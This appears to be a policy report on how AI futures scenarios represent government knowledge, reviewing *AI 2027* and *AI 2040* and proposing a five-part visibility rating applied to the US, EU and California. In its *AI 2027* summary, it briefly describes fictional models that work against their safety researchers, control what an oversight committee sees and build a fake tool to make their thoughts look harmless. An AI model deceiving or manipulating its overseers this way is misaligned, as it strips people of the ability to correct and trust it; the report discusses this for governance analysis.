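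Reports from employees can expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. That risk is a good reason to send the reports to a trained office with secure systems, but not to forbid them. A company's security measures can also conflict with whistleblowing. Zinner describes Anthropic's plan to record critical development work and use AI to look for threats from insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". Those records would be very useful to an investigator, but the company could also search them to find out who contacted the government. A law that required developers to keep such records would have to forbid that search.

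## How can a scenario of the future represent what a government knows?

People who plan for advanced AI often write scenarios, detailed stories of how the next few years might go. The writer has to decide when officials learn of each new danger, because the timing changes what they can do about it. Suppose a company discovers on 1 March that a model it uses internally can break into well-defended computer networks, and it plans to release the model on 1 September. If a government with the legal power to restrict the model finds out in March, it can limit internal use, make the company guard the weights and give network operators six months to fix their flaws. If it finds out in August, restricting the model achieves much less, because the company's engineers have already had it for five months and may have used it to build a successor.

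### What officials know in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published the scenario in April 2025. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

In January 2027, OpenBrain keeps its new model, Agent-2, for its own research. About 50 officials know what the model can do, including 15 at the White House and five at the AI Safety Institute. In February OpenBrain briefs the National Security Council and the Department of Defense, mainly to stay on good terms with the executive branch, which could stop the company and might find out anyway. The officials are most interested in Agent-2's hacking abilities. The President hears arguments for nationalising the company but only adds security requirements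 to its defence contract. China then steals the model. OpenBrain tells the White House, which puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team.

Other governments know much less. By May the President's advisers have seen an early version of the next model, Agent-3, but Britain knows nothing about it. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with Britain's institute before deploying them, but the agreement counted only external release as deployment. By August the White House understands that AIs are doing most of the AI research, and the President wonders whether they are trustworthy. OpenBrain replies that it has tested them extensively.

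In September the company's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and they circulate a memo. In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up a committee of company and government representatives to oversee OpenBrain. In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 internally.

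The officials' early knowledge helps them little because almost all of it comes from OpenBrain. One argument for continuing was that the evidence against Agent-4 was inconclusive, so independent tests might well have changed the two votes needed to reverse the committee's decision. After the vote, the committee is close to the research but understands less and less of it. Agent-5, the next model, controls which evidence the members see and builds a fake tool that makes Agent-5's thoughts look harmless.

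In the other ending, a superintelligence (an AI better than the best humans at everything) serves the committee's goals. The AI Futures Project describes the result as good for most of the world, but only because the committee uses its power kindly. A scenario therefore has to specify who in the government knows something, because if only a few officials share a secret, Congress and the courts are as uninformed as the public.

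### Knowledge as part of the plan in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the group's next scenario, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Early in the story, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that the act matters but "doesn't really change the situation", because the race with China continues. More knowledge leads to little action when a government fears that its rival won't stop. Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that several "Mythos moments", a reference to a powerful Anthropic model, then convince Washington that events are getting out of control. Washington makes a deal with China in 2029.

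Under the deal, each government learns what the other is training. Officials use sales records to trace existing chips and move them to data centres that both countries' auditors can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of the chips. By Alexander's account, it calculates that a country hiding the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to build an AI that gave it a decisive advantage. The two governments therefore know roughly how long they can rely on the deal. Other scenario writers could also use an estimate of what a government can't see to work out how long it can rely on an agreement.

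How much a government needs to know also depends on its policy. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares four arrangements:

- Almost all AI research is public, except for the weights and some other sensitive data.
- Researchers work inside a secure area, and auditors there publish partly redacted reports.
- Researchers and auditors stay inside the secure area and send out almost no information, so everyone else has to trust the auditors.
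- Governments ban AI research that needs large amounts of computing.

The ban requires the least knowledge, because declarations of computing power and physical inspections could be enough to enforce it. A managed slowdown requires officials to understand the research itself. The project prefers to make research public because officials would otherwise depend on experts from the companies they regulate, and because a few "overstretched government auditors" would be easier to fool than the whole public. However, the project very roughly estimates that 67% of advances in algorithms would leak under public research, compared with 47% under redacted reports and 14% under the strictest secrecy.

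In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) likes the idea but doubts that it will happen, because it would force the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets. Cotra instead expects a more limited system based on outside auditors.

Kokotajlo has also changed one part of the plan. In the Lawfare interview, he regretted leaving out serious domestic regulation in the years before the deal. In a later interview, summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, he recommended that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. That order is more realistic, since a government that can't see its own developers' work would struggle to prove to a rival that those developers had slowed down.

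### Scenarios built on other variables

The think tank CFG arranges five scenarios by the speed of AI progress and by how few developers control the most advanced systems. Neither factor determines what officials know. If only one company leads, the government has only one company to watch, but that company may find it easier to keep a secret. CFG notes that climate scenarios place their stories within broader patterns of governance capacity. A government's knowledge of AI could be part of such a pattern.

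The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* combines six uncertainties, including how fast AI improves and whether it remains controllable, into five scenarios. It leaves out any British policy response so that officials can use the scenarios to test policies. They could test each policy twice, first assuming that ministers learn about a model during training and then assuming that they learn about it at release. A policy that works only in the first case depends on information the government may not have.

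*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) calls for many competing scenarios because nobody has publicly worked through rival plans in as much depth as *AI 2040*. Eli Lifland, who helped write both scenarios, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one offers specific hypotheses to examine. A short rating of the government's knowledge is a compromise, because it makes a definite claim without requiring details such as which officials attended a briefing.

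### A rating for scenario writers

The scale below is original to this report, not an established index. It rates each of the five components of visibility as low, middle or high, based on facts that an outsider could observe or a scenario writer could invent.

| Component | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | No leading developer has to report on a model before release | Leading developers must report on training or internal use | Leading developers must report on both |
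| Timeliness | Officials usually hear of models at release and of incidents from the press | Officials get some early warning of models or prompt reports of incidents, with large gaps | Officials hear of training before it starts, and of incidents and near misses within days |
| Detail | Companies decide what to include, beyond a few basic facts | A law or official guidance lists the subjects to cover | Reports cover training, tests and the causes of incidents, and officials can demand the records |
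| Verifiability | Officials have neither the power nor an invitation to check | Officials have a power they seldom use, or need the company's consent | Officials or independent auditors check every leading developer each year, without needing consent |
| Ability to understand | Few or no specialists work on the information | A specialist team exists but is too small to follow every developer | Specialists review every report promptly and brief people who can act |

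The US federal government's ratings have changed twice since 2024:

| Component | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Middle: the 2023 order covered training plans | Low: President Trump had revoked the order | Low: no new duty has replaced it |
| Timeliness | Middle: companies reported plans in advance, but only in one survey | Low: only two developers had agreed to tests before release | Middle: the government invites all developers to give it access 30 days before release |
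| Detail | Middle: the order listed the subjects, including red-team results | Low: companies decided what to tell officials | Middle: the October guidance lists what to record and share |
| Verifiability | Middle: officials could inspect records but relied on written answers | Middle: officials tested models with the developers' consent | Middle: tests still need consent, and company-hired auditors are only starting |
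| Ability to understand | Low: the AI Safety Institute was new and had no testing agreements yet | Middle: the institute's successor had experience of testing | Middle: the NSA now tests models too, but skilled staff are scarce |

Verifiability gets the same rating on all three dates, but for different reasons, so a writer should keep the reason next to each rating. The middle rating for understanding in 2025 is generous. In November of that year, the think tank CNAS (2025) judged that technical expertise was still concentrated in a few companies and that the government was "playing catch-up".

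For the EU and California, the ratings at December 2026 are:

| Component | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Middle: developers must give notice of very large models, but the rules for internal use are disputed | Middle: large developers must summarise risks from internal use but need not announce training |
| Timeliness | Middle: the Code sets short deadlines for incidents but none for near misses | Middle: developers have 15 days to report an incident |
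| Detail | High: the technical file, model report and incident report cover all the main subjects | Low: an incident report needs only a "short and plain statement" |
| Verifiability | Middle: the AI Office can test models but has announced only written questions | Low: the reporting rules give Cal OES no power to inspect records |
| Ability to understand | Middle: the safety unit has specialists, but too few to follow every developer | Low: the reports go to an emergency-services agency |

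Some of these judgements could change quickly. If a court decided that the AI Act exempts all models before release, the EU's rating for coverage would fall to low. The US rating for timeliness would also fall to low if developers stopped accepting the US government's invitation.

### Why a total misleads

If each low rating counted for zero points, each middle rating for one and each high rating for two, the United States would total 4 in mid-2024, 2 in mid-2025 and 4 in December 2026. The EU would total 6 and California 2.

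The United States scores 4 both in 2024 and now, but for different reasons. In 2024 Washington had a right to know about training plans but little practice in testing models. It now has that practice but no longer has the right. California in 2026 and the United States in mid-2025 both score 2 but have no strengths in common. California has some coverage and reasonably prompt reports, while Washington had testers and some access.

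The total can even put governments in the wrong order. The hacking model that a company discovers on 1 March and releases on 1 September is an example, if the arrangements of December 2026 still apply. Washington might get access on 2 August, if the company agrees. Brussels might know that the model exists but would not receive the full account of its abilities until September. California, with the lowest score, could hear first, through the developer's quarterly summary of risks from internal use. But the summary could be vague or omit the danger, and the state has no clear permission to pass it on to Washington.

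A scenario writer should therefore trace each important fact through all five ratings. The plot then depends on the first weakness that affects that fact.

### More reports, less understanding

The ratings can also affect one another. Suppose California widened its reporting duty, as its agencies have proposed, without hiring specialists to read the extra reports. Its total score could rise even though the state understood less, because its rating for understanding is already too low to show the decline. A writer who adds reports to a scenario should also decide who reads them.

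Some American proposals combine disclosure rules with funding for the Commerce Department's testing centre. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* asks Congress to require incident reporting and to give the centre at least $84 million a year. A draft bill from June 2026 by the congressman Jay Obernolte and the congresswoman Lori Trahan would combine transparency rules like California's with $100 million a year for the centre, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In a scenario where Congress passes the rules without the money, the government's coverage would improve but its understanding could decline.

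### Falling behind without a change in law

Visibility can also fall without any change in the law. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain cites its models' dangerous research abilities as a reason not to tell the public about them, so the public's knowledge of AI grows steadily more outdated. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of the Institute for Progress's proposals, warns that much of the best information about automated AI research already stays inside companies, which could leave the government unprepared.

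Suppose officials learn about models only at release. If companies release a model three months after they start using it, officials are three months behind. If companies later wait six months, and AI has doubled the speed of their research, officials are behind by a year of progress at the old speed. That gap in progress is four times as large, but an index of laws would show no change.

A scenario writer can measure a reporting delay by how much AI progress happens during it, as well as in days. In *AI 2027*, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress about 50 times as fast by September 2027. At that speed, a company that used all of California's 15 days to report an incident would make as much algorithmic progress in that time as it would have made in about two years without AI's help.
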